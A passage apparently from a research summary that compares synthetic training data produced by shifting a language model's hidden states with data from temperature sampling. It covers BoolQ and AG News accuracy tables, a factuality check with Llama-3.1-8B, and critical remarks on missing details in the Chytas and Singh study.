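| Training data | BoolQ, Qwen2.5-0.5B | BoolQ, GPT-Neo-1.3B | AG News, Qwen2.5-0.5B | AG News, GPT-Neo-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 62.5% | 62.2% | 30.7% | 23.5% |
| Temperature sampling | 64.2% | 64.8% | 82.9% | 51.0% |
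| Shifted hidden states | 69.3% | 67.8% | 85.6% | 72.1% |

The shifted hidden states gave better data in all four cases, although most of the gain on AG News came from having any synthetic data. The 21-point lead with GPT-Neo is uncertain because the model's results with temperature sampling varied by about 19 points either way. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B listed facts about 35 famous people, and the share of facts that an LLM judge rated as true was about 20 percentage points higher with shifted hidden states.

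Chytas and Singh don't state the temperature they used for the comparison. If it was well above 1, a moderate setting might have produced far fewer false facts. They also didn't train models on data from the ten different instructions, so it is unclear whether shifting the hidden states works as well as changing the prompt. Changing the prompt is easier for most users, since shifting the hidden states requires access to the model's internal computations, which a standard API doesn't provide.
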